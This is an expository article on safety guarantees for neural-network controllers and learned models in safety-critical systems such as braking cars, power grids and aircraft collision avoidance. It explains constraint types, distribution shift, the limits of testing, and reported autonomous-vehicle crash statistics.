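# Constraint Guarantees and Physical Fidelity for Learned Components in Safety-Critical Control

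## Feedback control, learned components and three kinds of limit

Safety-critical control is the automatic operation of physical systems whose failure can injure people or destroy equipment, such as aircraft, cars, robots, electricity grids and the cooling plants of large buildings. Engineers long wrote the control rules by hand, using equations that describe the machine, but increasingly they fit some part of the control system to data instead. That part is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match recorded examples or score well on a task. This makes it harder to establish a constraint guarantee, a proof that the system stays within stated limits under stated assumptions. It also raises the question of physical fidelity, which is how closely a learned model of a machine matches the machine's behavior.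 The two problems are connected because a model's errors carry over to any guarantee derived from it, unless the proof allows for them.

### The control loop and the car

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) define it broadly as a physical process that can be influenced from outside. A controller measures the plant, computes a command and sends it to an actuator, a device such as a brake or motor that acts on the plant. The plant responds, and the controller measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook's opening chapter, calls systems connected in a cycle like this one closed loop, and calls them open loop when the cycle is broken.

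Feedback lets a controller correct for things nobody predicted. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) gives the centrifugal governor of the 1780s as an early example. When a steam engine sped up, spinning balls swung outward and closed the throttle, which slowed the engine. But feedback can also make a stable plant oscillate or diverge, and it carries sensor noise into the plant's motion. The book adds that cause-and-effect reasoning about a feedback loop is unreliable because each half drives the other, so the loop has to be analysed as a whole. This matters for neural networks because their developers often report accuracy on recorded data, which measures the network alone rather than the whole loop.

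Take a car that drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Two numbers make up its state: the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. The control input $u$ is the deceleration that the controller requests, and $b$ is the maximum braking, the largest deceleration that brakes and tyres can deliver. If the controller issues a new command every $\Delta$ seconds, then until the car stands still

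$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a_k\Delta^2, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - a_k\Delta, \qquad a_k = \min(\max(u_k,0),\,b) + w_k.$$

Here $k$ is the step number, $a_k$ is the car's actual deceleration, and $w_k$ is the disturbance, meaning whatever affects the motion but is outside the controller's command. Two typical sources are the slope of the road and uncertainty about the car's mass, according to University of Illinois lecture slides on speed control. A downhill slope makes $w_k$ negative, so the car slows less than the controller commanded.

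Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the same thing for any plant as $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $w$ the disturbance. The function $f$ is the dynamics model, which gives the next state from the present values of these three. The model that the engineer has written down or fitted is never quite the same as the function that the plant follows.

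The example is close to a real legal test. The US federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car approaching a stopped vehicle at between 10 and 80 km/h to stop without contact when the driver does not brake. The test starts five seconds from impact, so $d$ is about 111 metres at 80 km/h. The standard takes effect for large manufacturers on 1 September 2029, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed in November 2026 to move that date to 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

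### Where learning enters

A learned component can be the controller itself. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, writes it as $u_k = g(x_k, x_{ref}, \theta)$, where $x_{ref}$ is the desired state and $\theta$ is the network's weights. In the car, $g$ would turn distance and speed, or raw camera images, into a braking request. Engineers train such functions on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries commands and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (2026) uses demonstrations. Its network learned to drive an artificial leg from recordings of controllers that specialists had tuned for each wearer.

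Learning can instead supply the dynamics model. Brunke and colleagues split $f$ into a known part and a part fitted from data. For the car, the equations above would be the known part, and a network might learn how the real deceleration depends on brake temperature, load and wet asphalt. A controller can use such a model to predict the outcomes of several possible commands before it picks one. The model can also stand in for the plant while a learned controller trains. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) explains that controllers are trained in simulation because reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, some of them dangerous. A simulated crash does no damage, but a controller trained in simulation may fail on the real machine where the machine behaves differently from the simulation. Roboticists call this discrepancy the sim-to-real gap.

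In other systems the network only advises, and a person or a conventional solver decides whether to act on the advice. This is seen most clearly in electricity grids, where operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading anything. A network can propose an answer quickly and leave the checking to a solver. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) retains an optimisation step for strict compliance with the limits, on the ground that no network predicts generator settings without error. It also offers a faster, simpler solver for operators who can tolerate small violations. *UNION* (2026), another learned grid solver, corrects its proposals by adjusting generator settings. It stops when every limit holds, when no further adjustment helps, or when it reaches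 its maximum number of attempts, so it can end without a usable answer.

Mistakes are easier to intercept when a system advises a person than when it controls the plant directly, because a controller's mistakes reach the plant within the same step, but the person still needs time to act. The braking standard, for example, requires a warning to the driver as well as automatic braking. In some test runs, the brake pedal is pressed one second after the warning begins, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in that second.

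Engineers use learned components when they lack a good model or when conventional computation is too slow. El Mabsout points to plants for which defining a good model remains an open problem, and to others whose models take too long to evaluate. Brunke and colleagues mention a robot that picks up a load with an unknown mass distribution. Lippi's cases are humanoid robots and powered leg braces. In the grid work, the main attraction is speed, because a trained network replaces much of a slow numerical search with a fixed, short computation. El Mabsout notes that verifying a controller requires a model accurate enough to support the proof. Engineers who turn to learning because they have no good model therefore also lack the usual basis for a guarantee.

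### Safety limits, physical limits and physical laws

*Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) sets out a common simplified form of the grid problem, with a power balance equation at each bus (a junction of the network), lower and upper bounds on each generator's output, and bounds on the flow along each line. A solver treats all of these as constraints on one optimisation, but in a real grid they have very different consequences when a learned component gets them wrong.

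A safety limit is a bound that people set and that the plant is able to cross. For the car, it is $d > 0$, meaning no contact, though a more cautious designer might require two metres. Nothing in the brakes or tyres enforces it. People also set the voltage limits on a power grid, and these can differ between countries. Power Magazine reports that rules elsewhere in Europe used a range of 380 to 420 kilovolts for this class of line, while Spanish rules temporarily permitted up to 435 kilovolts. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, which left little or no margin between permitted operation and disconnection. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the voltage rose above 435 kilovolts as more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disconnected from the Spanish grid, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian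 blackout*.

A physical limit is a bound on what the equipment can do, and the equipment itself enforces it. If $b$ is 10 m/s² and the controller requests 15, the car decelerates at 10. The minimum in the equation for $a_k$ represents this limit. Engineers call the effect actuator saturation. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Glossary* explains that a control signal can be arbitrarily large, but the device that receives it has a maximum. The glossary's example is a heating element, which can heat only so fast and cannot cool at all. University of Illinois slides on saturation add the examples of a car's steering angle, limited to 30 degrees to either side, and the control surfaces on an aircraft's wings, which may be able to turn no faster than 130 degrees per second. On the grid, the counterpart is a generator's maximum output. A 500-megawatt generator cannot produce 600 megawatts, even when instructed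 to.

Clipping keeps the command within the limit but does not ensure that the plant behaves safely. The Illinois slides warn of large overshoot and oscillation when the control algorithm ignores the limit. Because $b$ is finite, a car can be so close to an obstacle and moving so fast that no command can prevent a collision. The value of $b$ also depends on the road surface. The test surface in the eCFR standard has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, which corresponds to a $b$ of roughly 10 m/s² for a comparable tyre, and a wet road gives less. The car can never exceed the real $b$, but the value stored in its software can easily be too high.

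Some bounds that look physical are safety limits. In the optimisation, a power line's rated flow has the same algebraic form as the generator bounds, but the line can carry more than its rating. When it does, it heats up and sags, and the damage comes later. A bound is a safety limit rather than a physical one if the equipment can exceed it but is damaged as a result.

A plant always obeys physical laws, so the controller does not have to enforce them. But a learned component can produce an output that contradicts a physical law, and that output is then either a false prediction or an instruction that cannot be carried out. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and approaching it at a steady 20 m/s. After one second the gap must be 10 metres. If a network predicts a gap of 25 metres, the error is dangerous because the controller would act as if it had 15 metres more road than it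 does. If a planning network outputs a trajectory in which the car holds 20 m/s but the gap shrinks by only 5 metres in that second, no sequence of braking commands can produce it. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) cautions that deep-learning models without built-in constraints may violate fundamental physical principles and give unrealistic or unstable predictions.

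The most important law on a grid is the balance of power, which requires the power flowing into every bus to equal the power flowing out. A neural network's proposed settings usually miss this balance by some amount, called the residual. *UNION* acknowledges small residuals in individual predictions. *GENCO* (2026), a neural solver for the same family of problems, rightly reports residuals separately from line overloads, and gives an average residual below 1% of the average power when it computes the flows for given settings. Its design also shows that an error can move from one kind of limit to another. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which does no net work but supports the voltage, and *GENCO* calculates each generator's share of it from the balance equations instead of predicting it with the neural network. This makes the reactive residual exactly zero at the buses where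 generators regulate the voltage, but the calculated share can exceed what the generator can supply. The excess is tiny, at most 0.036% of the average limit, but this figure is also an average, and a guarantee concerns the worst case.

The three kinds of limit also enter the mathematics differently. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints on the state, such as staying in lane, from constraints on the input, such as actuator limits. Safety limits are mostly state constraints, and physical limits are mostly input constraints. Physical laws are neither, because they are part of the dynamics $f$. They hold automatically when $f$ comes from a mechanics textbook, but someone has to add them back when a network replaces it.

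### Distribution shift

Training fits a network to its training data, and distribution shift is the difference between those data and the conditions in use. The simplest case is a change in the environment. *Planning for Change* (2026) describes a robot that learned to push objects across a table with one kind of surface. Its performance can fall when conditions differ from training, and the mismatch is largest once the robot touches the object, because the motion then depends on local friction and the shape of the contact. The paper's remedy is to use the learned controller for the approach, then switch to a different method that adapts as it runs.

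Shift can also occur when the environment stays the same, because the controller determines which states the plant visits. If the car's network is trained on recordings of careful drivers, who brake early, the data contain almost no moments at 20 m/s with 15 metres to go. A network that copies these drivers slightly imperfectly may brake a little late, taking the car into states that the recordings barely cover, where its next command is likely to be worse. Measurements on the artificial leg showed something similar. At the ankle, the network agreed well with the reference controller on recorded data but deviated substantially once it controlled the leg. At the knee, it differed from the reference in both settings, so the closed loop cannot fully explain the difference there.

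Lippi gives the effect an approximate formula for a network that works alongside a stabilising conventional controller:

$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1}\,\Lambda\,\tilde{\theta}.$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the error in the trained weights, and $\Lambda$ converts it into a displacement of the state over one step. The matrix $\Phi$ describes how the closed loop carries a small deviation forward, and $(I-\Phi)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, adds up what remains of that displacement over the following steps. Any weight error that affects the plant therefore shifts it from its intended state by a bounded amount. The analysis holds only near the intended operating point, and Lippi's demonstration is a simulated oscillator with one joint, so the result is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the size of the effect in a real machine.

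Lippi also describes a fault that arises earlier, during data collection. An unstable plant needs a working controller while engineers record the data, and that controller reacts to disturbances. Suppose drivers brake harder on downhill stretches and the recordings omit the slope. In the data, hard braking then produces less deceleration than it would on a flat road, and a network trained on them may underestimate the brakes. More data of the same kind would not correct this error.

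The braking test shows how narrow tested conditions can be. The runs towards another vehicle take place in daylight, between 0 and 40 °C, on dry and nearly level pavement, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. A pass is good evidence of performance in those conditions, but much weaker evidence of performance on a wet road at dusk. CollisionWeek reports that the agency's tests found current systems struggling at high speed and in low light. It is impossible to judge whether distribution shift is to blame without knowing what data the manufacturers trained on.

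## What a constraint guarantee promises

A constraint guarantee covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs nobody has tested. Passing the federal braking test, by comparison, shows only that a car stopped in the test runs. How much protection the guarantee gives depends on how the designers wrote the constraint and what they assumed.

### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues write each limit as a function $c$ of the state, the command and the disturbance, and the limit holds whenever $c$ is zero or negative. If the car has to stay at least two metres from the obstacle, $c = 2 - d$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety according to what designers can promise about $c$.

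The highest, Level III, is the hard constraint:

$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k = 0, \dots, N.$$

A single violation in any run that the assumptions allow refutes a hard guarantee. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that absolute safety may be unattainable when the uncertainty has no bound. If the designers model the car's slope and load with a bell curve, arbitrarily large disturbances have some small probability, and no controller can keep the two metres in every case. A hard constraint therefore requires an assumed limit on the disturbance. Hard constraints are also difficult to learn. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), engineers often enforce them with a separate component, such as a safety filter that checks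 each command before it reaches the plant.

Level II is the chance constraint, which allows violations but limits their probability:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p \quad \text{for every step } k.$$

In this formula, $p$ applies to each step separately, which matters a great deal in long runs.

Level I, the lowest, is the soft constraint. It replaces the zero on the right-hand side with an allowance $\epsilon$:

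$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \ge 0.$$

The optimiser chooses $\epsilon$ and incurs a penalty for any value above zero. Suppose the penalty is 10 points per metre inside the two-metre margin, and the extra braking needed to stay out of the margin adds 15 points. The plan with the lowest total then stops one metre from the obstacle, and the controller has worked as designed. Penalties during training have the same weakness. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Hard Constraints* that such penalties can reduce violations on the training data but do not guarantee that the constraints hold over the whole domain.

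### Budgets for expected cost

Reinforcement learning usually limits an average over runs instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le \xi.$$

The left-hand side is the expected total cost of a run, and $\xi$ is the budget. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute this form's popularity to its close match with the reward objective, which is also an expected sum. An algorithm can train on a weighted sum of the two. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless place this form at Level I, beside the penalties.

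For example, suppose each step in violation has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and the budget is an average of 0.01 per run. A policy (a learned controller) can then break the limit for one step in every 100 runs and still meet the budget. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could break the limit 100 times a day and stay within the budget.

With this particular cost, though, the budget does give a real guarantee. A run with any violation adds at least 1 to the count, so, as Wachi and colleagues show,

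$$\Pr(\text{any violation during the run}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in violation}].$$

A proven budget of 0.01 therefore means that at least 99% of runs have no violation. But a policy can meet that 99% standard and still exceed the budget. If it breaks the limit in one run of 200, for 50 steps each time, it averages 0.25 violations per run, which is 25 times the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a suitable cost can imply a bound on the probability of a violation over a whole run, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

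Other costs break the link. If the designers sum $c = 2 - d$ directly, safe steps contribute negative costs, so a step at 30 metres (−28) more than cancels a later step at one metre (+1). Wachi and colleagues restrict costs to values between 0 and 1, and they stress that their analysis needs positive costs. Discounting causes a less obvious failure. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a violation 100 seconds into the run has a weight of about 0.00004. A car that crashes at that moment in every run, and remains in violation from then on, accumulates a discounted cost of about 0.004, less than half the budget of 0.01.

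Level I is therefore the right place for the general formula, but it is too low for a proven, undiscounted count of violations. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also classifies the whole family as soft constraints. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that a budget controls the probability of reaching an unsafe state only indirectly. A practical objection, which Mestres and colleagues observe, is that the usual algorithms do not generally stay within the budget throughout training.

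### One step or the whole run

A chance constraint of 99.9% sounds strict. But a controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and if the errors at different steps are independent, the probability of an hour without violation is

$$0.999^{36000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-16}.$$

On average there would be 36 violations an hour. For a 99% chance of no violations over the whole hour, the probability of a violation at each step must fall to $1 - 0.99^{1/36000}$, or about 3 in 10 million. The Level I budget of 0.01 violations per run, if proven, is therefore a far stronger guarantee than this Level II constraint. The levels describe the form of a guarantee, but judging its strength requires the numbers and the time span.

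Independence is usually a poor assumption in a control loop, because a car that is too close to an obstacle is likely to still be too close a tenth of a second later. With a per-step probability of 99.9%, the probability of satisfying the constraint for the whole hour could be 99.9%, if all the violations fall in one run out of 1,000, or zero, if every run has at least one violation.

Boole's inequality avoids the assumption. It bounds the probability of at least one violation by the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, whether or not they are related. Wang and Gros use it to find the per-step probability $s$ that is enough to ensure a probability $S$ over $N$ steps:

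$$s \ge \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

For the hour of driving, this again allows about 3 violations in 10 million steps. Boole's inequality counts a long violation once for every step it lasts, so the controller may have to keep a much larger safety margin than the 99% target requires. Designers can reduce this margin by dividing the total risk unequally. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives each constraint its own share and requires only that the shares sum to no more than the total. The car could then use most of its 1% risk near obstacles and almost none on an empty road. Wang and Gros argue that an earlier method of this kind needs heavy computation and remains conservative.

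Engineers still use per-step constraints because they are easier to compute than whole-run constraints, which involve the probability of entire trajectories. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) explains this difference and also warns that the phrase "joint chance constraint" is used inconsistently. Some authors use it for all the limits at one step, others for all the limits over the whole mission, and others for the short window over which a controller predicts. A claim of 99% joint safety could therefore mean any of these.

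Even a whole-run guarantee applies only from the start of the run. Wang and Gros show that a controller with a 99% guarantee can reach a state from which its chance of finishing safely is much lower. The average chance across all runs still safe at that point remains at least 99%, but that average is not the relevant figure for passengers in a car that has just hit ice.

### The parts of a guarantee

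Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A complete statement has six parts: the constraint, the starting states, the allowed disturbances, the model, the measurements, and the time span.

The car starts 25 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its controller brakes fully from the first step. The maximum braking $b$ is 10 m/s², and the disturbance reduces it by at most 1 m/s², which corresponds to a downhill slope of about one in ten. The car then slows at 9 m/s² or more and stops within $20^2 / (2 \times 9) = 22.2$ metres, leaving a gap of 2.8 metres. This proves that the car does not hit the obstacle before it comes to rest. Each row of the table changes only one of the six parts.

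| Part | In the proof | After the change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No contact | At least 3 metres | Stops at 2.8 metres and breaks the limit |
| Starting states | 20 m/s | 22 m/s | Needs 26.9 metres and hits the obstacle |
| Disturbances | Up to 1 m/s² | Up to 3 m/s² | Needs 28.6 metres and hits the obstacle |
| Model | $b$ = 10 m/s² | Real $b$ = 7 m/s², on a wet road | Needs 33.3 metres and hits the obstacle |
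| Measurements | Exact distance | Sensor reads 25 metres at a true 22 | Needs 22.2 metres and hits the obstacle |
| Time span | Until standstill | Brakes release on the slope afterwards | Rolls into the obstacle 2.4 seconds later |

The proof is still mathematically correct in every row, but it no longer applies to the car. At 22 m/s on a level road, the car would still stop just in time, after 24.2 metres, but the original proof does not guarantee this.

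Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a much harder case. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn, and its developers had proposed replacing a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. The constraint required the two aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally whenever they had no vertical separation. Runs started with them more than 60,760 feet apart. Bak and Tran made the other assumptions as favourable as they could: the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft using ACAS Xu followed each instruction at once in an ideal turn.

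The system still failed. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, then works backwards from every unsafe state to check whether it can be reached from a permitted starting state. When a proof failed, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision. With tighter limits on the speed of the controlled aircraft, they could prove the rounded version safe. The safety result therefore depends on the speeds assumed for that aircraft.

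Here too, the guarantee covers only certain times, because the analysis checks for collisions once a second. At the top permitted speeds, two aircraft can approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, so one could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran describe an extension that would cover the time between checks.

A probabilistic guarantee can also have all six parts. Kong and colleagues seek to prove that, from every starting state in a given set, a plant will reach a goal before it enters an unsafe region, with at least a stated probability. They look for a function of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta$ in the unsafe region, and falls on average as the plant moves. The function has at most a $1/\beta$ chance of ever reaching $\beta$, so $\beta = 100$ gives a probability of at least 99%. This bound does not depend on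 the number of steps, so it does not weaken over time as the guarantee did in the hour of driving. The guarantee ends when the plant reaches the goal.

Kong and colleagues use a neural network for this function, and the conditions must then hold at every state. Bouvier points out that learned safety certificates are valid only where the network satisfies the required equations, and that nobody can check a continuous space point by point. Kong and colleagues instead divide the space into cells and bound the network's output over each one, which works for systems with up to about five state variables. If designers estimate probabilities from recorded data, as in conformal prediction, the guarantee also depends on new data resembling the old.

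A theorem may also rest on assumptions that the real machine does not meet. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their training method keeps violations below a bound that depends on estimation errors. They then run the trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions do not hold in those experiments. The robots' good behaviour is therefore a test result that the theorem does not cover.

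### Accuracy, stability, robustness and test records

Developers often report other good properties of a learned component, but none of them is a constraint guarantee. Accuracy, for example, is usually an average. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle in a million camera frames and is wrong by 10 metres in 1,000 of them. Those errors add only one centimetre to the average error, but each far exceeds the 2.8-metre margin in the braking proof above.

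Stability usually means that the plant stays close to a desired state or converges to it. A stable system can still violate a constraint. For example, a parking robot might start 27 metres from a wall and have to stop 2 metres away. If its controller overshoots the target by 10% of the initial 25-metre error and then settles, the equations describe a stable system, but the robot hits the wall before it can settle. A machine can also satisfy the constraint without being stable in this sense, by moving around within its limits forever and never settling.

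Robustness means that a particular property survives a stated range of disturbances, so a robustness guarantee covers only that property. Brunke and colleagues explain that robust control guarantees stability under bounded disturbances. Robust model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step while allowing for those disturbances, adds guarantees for state and input limits. A drone with only the stability guarantee might recover from any load up to one kilogram but sink 80 centimetres first, so it would hit the ground if it started at a height of half a metre. In reinforcement learning, robust methods often minimise the worst-case cost, but even the lowest achievable worst case can include a collision.

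*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that testing alone cannot rule out failures, so a good test record is not a guarantee, though it is easily mistaken for one. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined five policies that had learned a fairly simple navigation task. The policies succeeded in about 95% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Formal verification, which analyses the network mathematically over whole ranges of inputs, still found inputs at which each policy could steer into a wall. This rules out a guarantee over the full range of inputs examined, but it does not give a collision rate, because some of the unsafe inputs may be rare or may never arise in a real run.

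## The argument for hard guarantees

The case for requiring a hard guarantee on a learned controller has five premises:

1. Some violations are irreversible or intolerable.
2. Training with penalties does not exclude them.
3. Testing cannot show that they are rare enough.
4. Conditions in use differ from those in training, and optimised controllers run close to their limits because performance is often best there.
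5. A guarantee is available at an acceptable cost.

The first four points are reasons to want a guarantee. The fifth, which is the most doubtful, is the claim that engineers can get one. The third has mathematical support, but its strength depends on how rare failures must be.

### Premise 1: irreversible harm

A reward summed over a run lets later good performance offset an earlier failure. This is reasonable for a cooling plant that lets an office warm by two degrees, since it can cool the office again within the hour, but not for a car that hits a pedestrian, since the harm can't be undone. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the historical requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours.

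Those figures are tiny but not zero, and safety engineers have always accepted some residual risk. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) follows the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows some risk to remain once removing more would cost too much. Human operators have no proof of safety either. US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, yet a new driver still needs only to pass a test.

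Residual risk turns out to be compatible with a hard guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional. If the proof is correct, a violation can occur only when one of its assumptions is false, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \Pr(\text{at least one assumption fails}).$$

In the braking proof, the remaining risk is that an assumption fails, for example because the road is wet or a distance is misread, and designers can work to make those failures as rare as reasonably practicable.

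The comparison with human operators is harder to answer. One reply is that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the average failure rate of human drivers is fairly well known, whereas a new controller starts with neither a record nor a proof. But this implies that a long enough record could replace a proof, so the case for requiring a proof depends largely on how long that record would have to be.

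### Premise 2: penalties and rare events

Reinforcement learning methods typically do not guarantee safety, as Mehr notes in *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*, the summary of a US research grant that runs from 2026 to 2028. A grant summary is weak evidence on its own, but the mechanism behind the claim is simple enough to check by hand.

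One objection is that designers can raise the penalty. In the earlier example, doubling the penalty to 20 points per metre would have made the extra braking worthwhile and kept the car out of its two-metre margin. More generally, for many optimisation problems, any penalty above some finite threshold gives the same solution as the hard constraint.

That result assumes a solver that finds the true optimum of the true expected cost. A training procedure only estimates the cost from the training runs. Suppose a policy crashes in one run out of 10 million, and training consists of a million runs. The probability that training contains no crash at all is about $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%. If it contains none, the size of the crash penalty makes no difference, because the estimated crash rate is zero. Designers can start more runs in dangerous states, which helps a great deal, but only with the dangers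 they have thought of.

Penalties alone do not guarantee safety or stability, but they can be part of a method that does. In the Caltech thesis *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) trains networks by sampling individual states and penalising violations of a condition that should hold at each of them. If the condition holds throughout the relevant region, safety or stability follows for whole trajectories. Low penalties on the samples do not prove that it holds throughout the region, so one of the thesis's methods adds a verification step that checks points on the region's boundary and then proves that the condition also holds between them.

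### Premise 3: how much testing is enough

Suppose that each hour of operation ends in failure with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ hours without failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence, testers need a run of successes that would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if $p$ were the true rate:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

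The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is nearly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. Equivalently, $n$ trials without failure give a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

| Target | Rate | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours | $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |
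| US road deaths, 2013 | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Reported US road injuries, 2013 | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported US road crashes | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

Butler and Finelli make the case for the first row with a slightly different calculation. They take a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure in testing is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

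They then examine two ways round the problem, both of which resemble methods used in machine learning. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, much as engineers retrain a network on its mistakes. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

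The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, then two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. There is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes from several neural networks trained on the same data.

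#### Simulation and slow systems

Testing has become much cheaper since then. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten units, but a copy of a neural network costs almost nothing. A million simulated copies, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in three hours. However, the resulting bound applies to the simulator. It carries over to the plant only if the simulator has enough physical fidelity to generate rare events about as often as they occur in the world and to reproduce the plant's response to them. Checking this to one part in a billion would require a comparable quantity of real data.

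Slow systems are an exception, because the required rate per decision is less strict when a system makes few decisions, so testers need fewer trials. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate 1.3 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day and 32 years for one input an hour. Running the tests on a hundred computers would reduce the 32 years to about four months. Butler and Finelli doubt that this exception helps with real-time control, because a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second and slower systems usually need longer for each test. It could help with a program that only sets targets for a cooling plant, provided again that the simulated building is accurate.

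Ashmore also shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he concedes that this will not be practical in every case. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientifically justified claims are possible, but only at relatively modest levels of reliability.

#### Test driving

Cars are the obvious example of modest levels. Kalra and Paddock calculated the road figures in the table, and they stress that these are lower bounds, since no fleet will drive hundreds of millions of miles perfectly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would need to be involved in about 96 deaths. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with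 an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving before release.

They were right about testing before release, but fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive:

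| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, which is a seventh of the benchmark rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

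These are the company's own figures. The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), one of Waymo's safety publications, analysed 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly worse.

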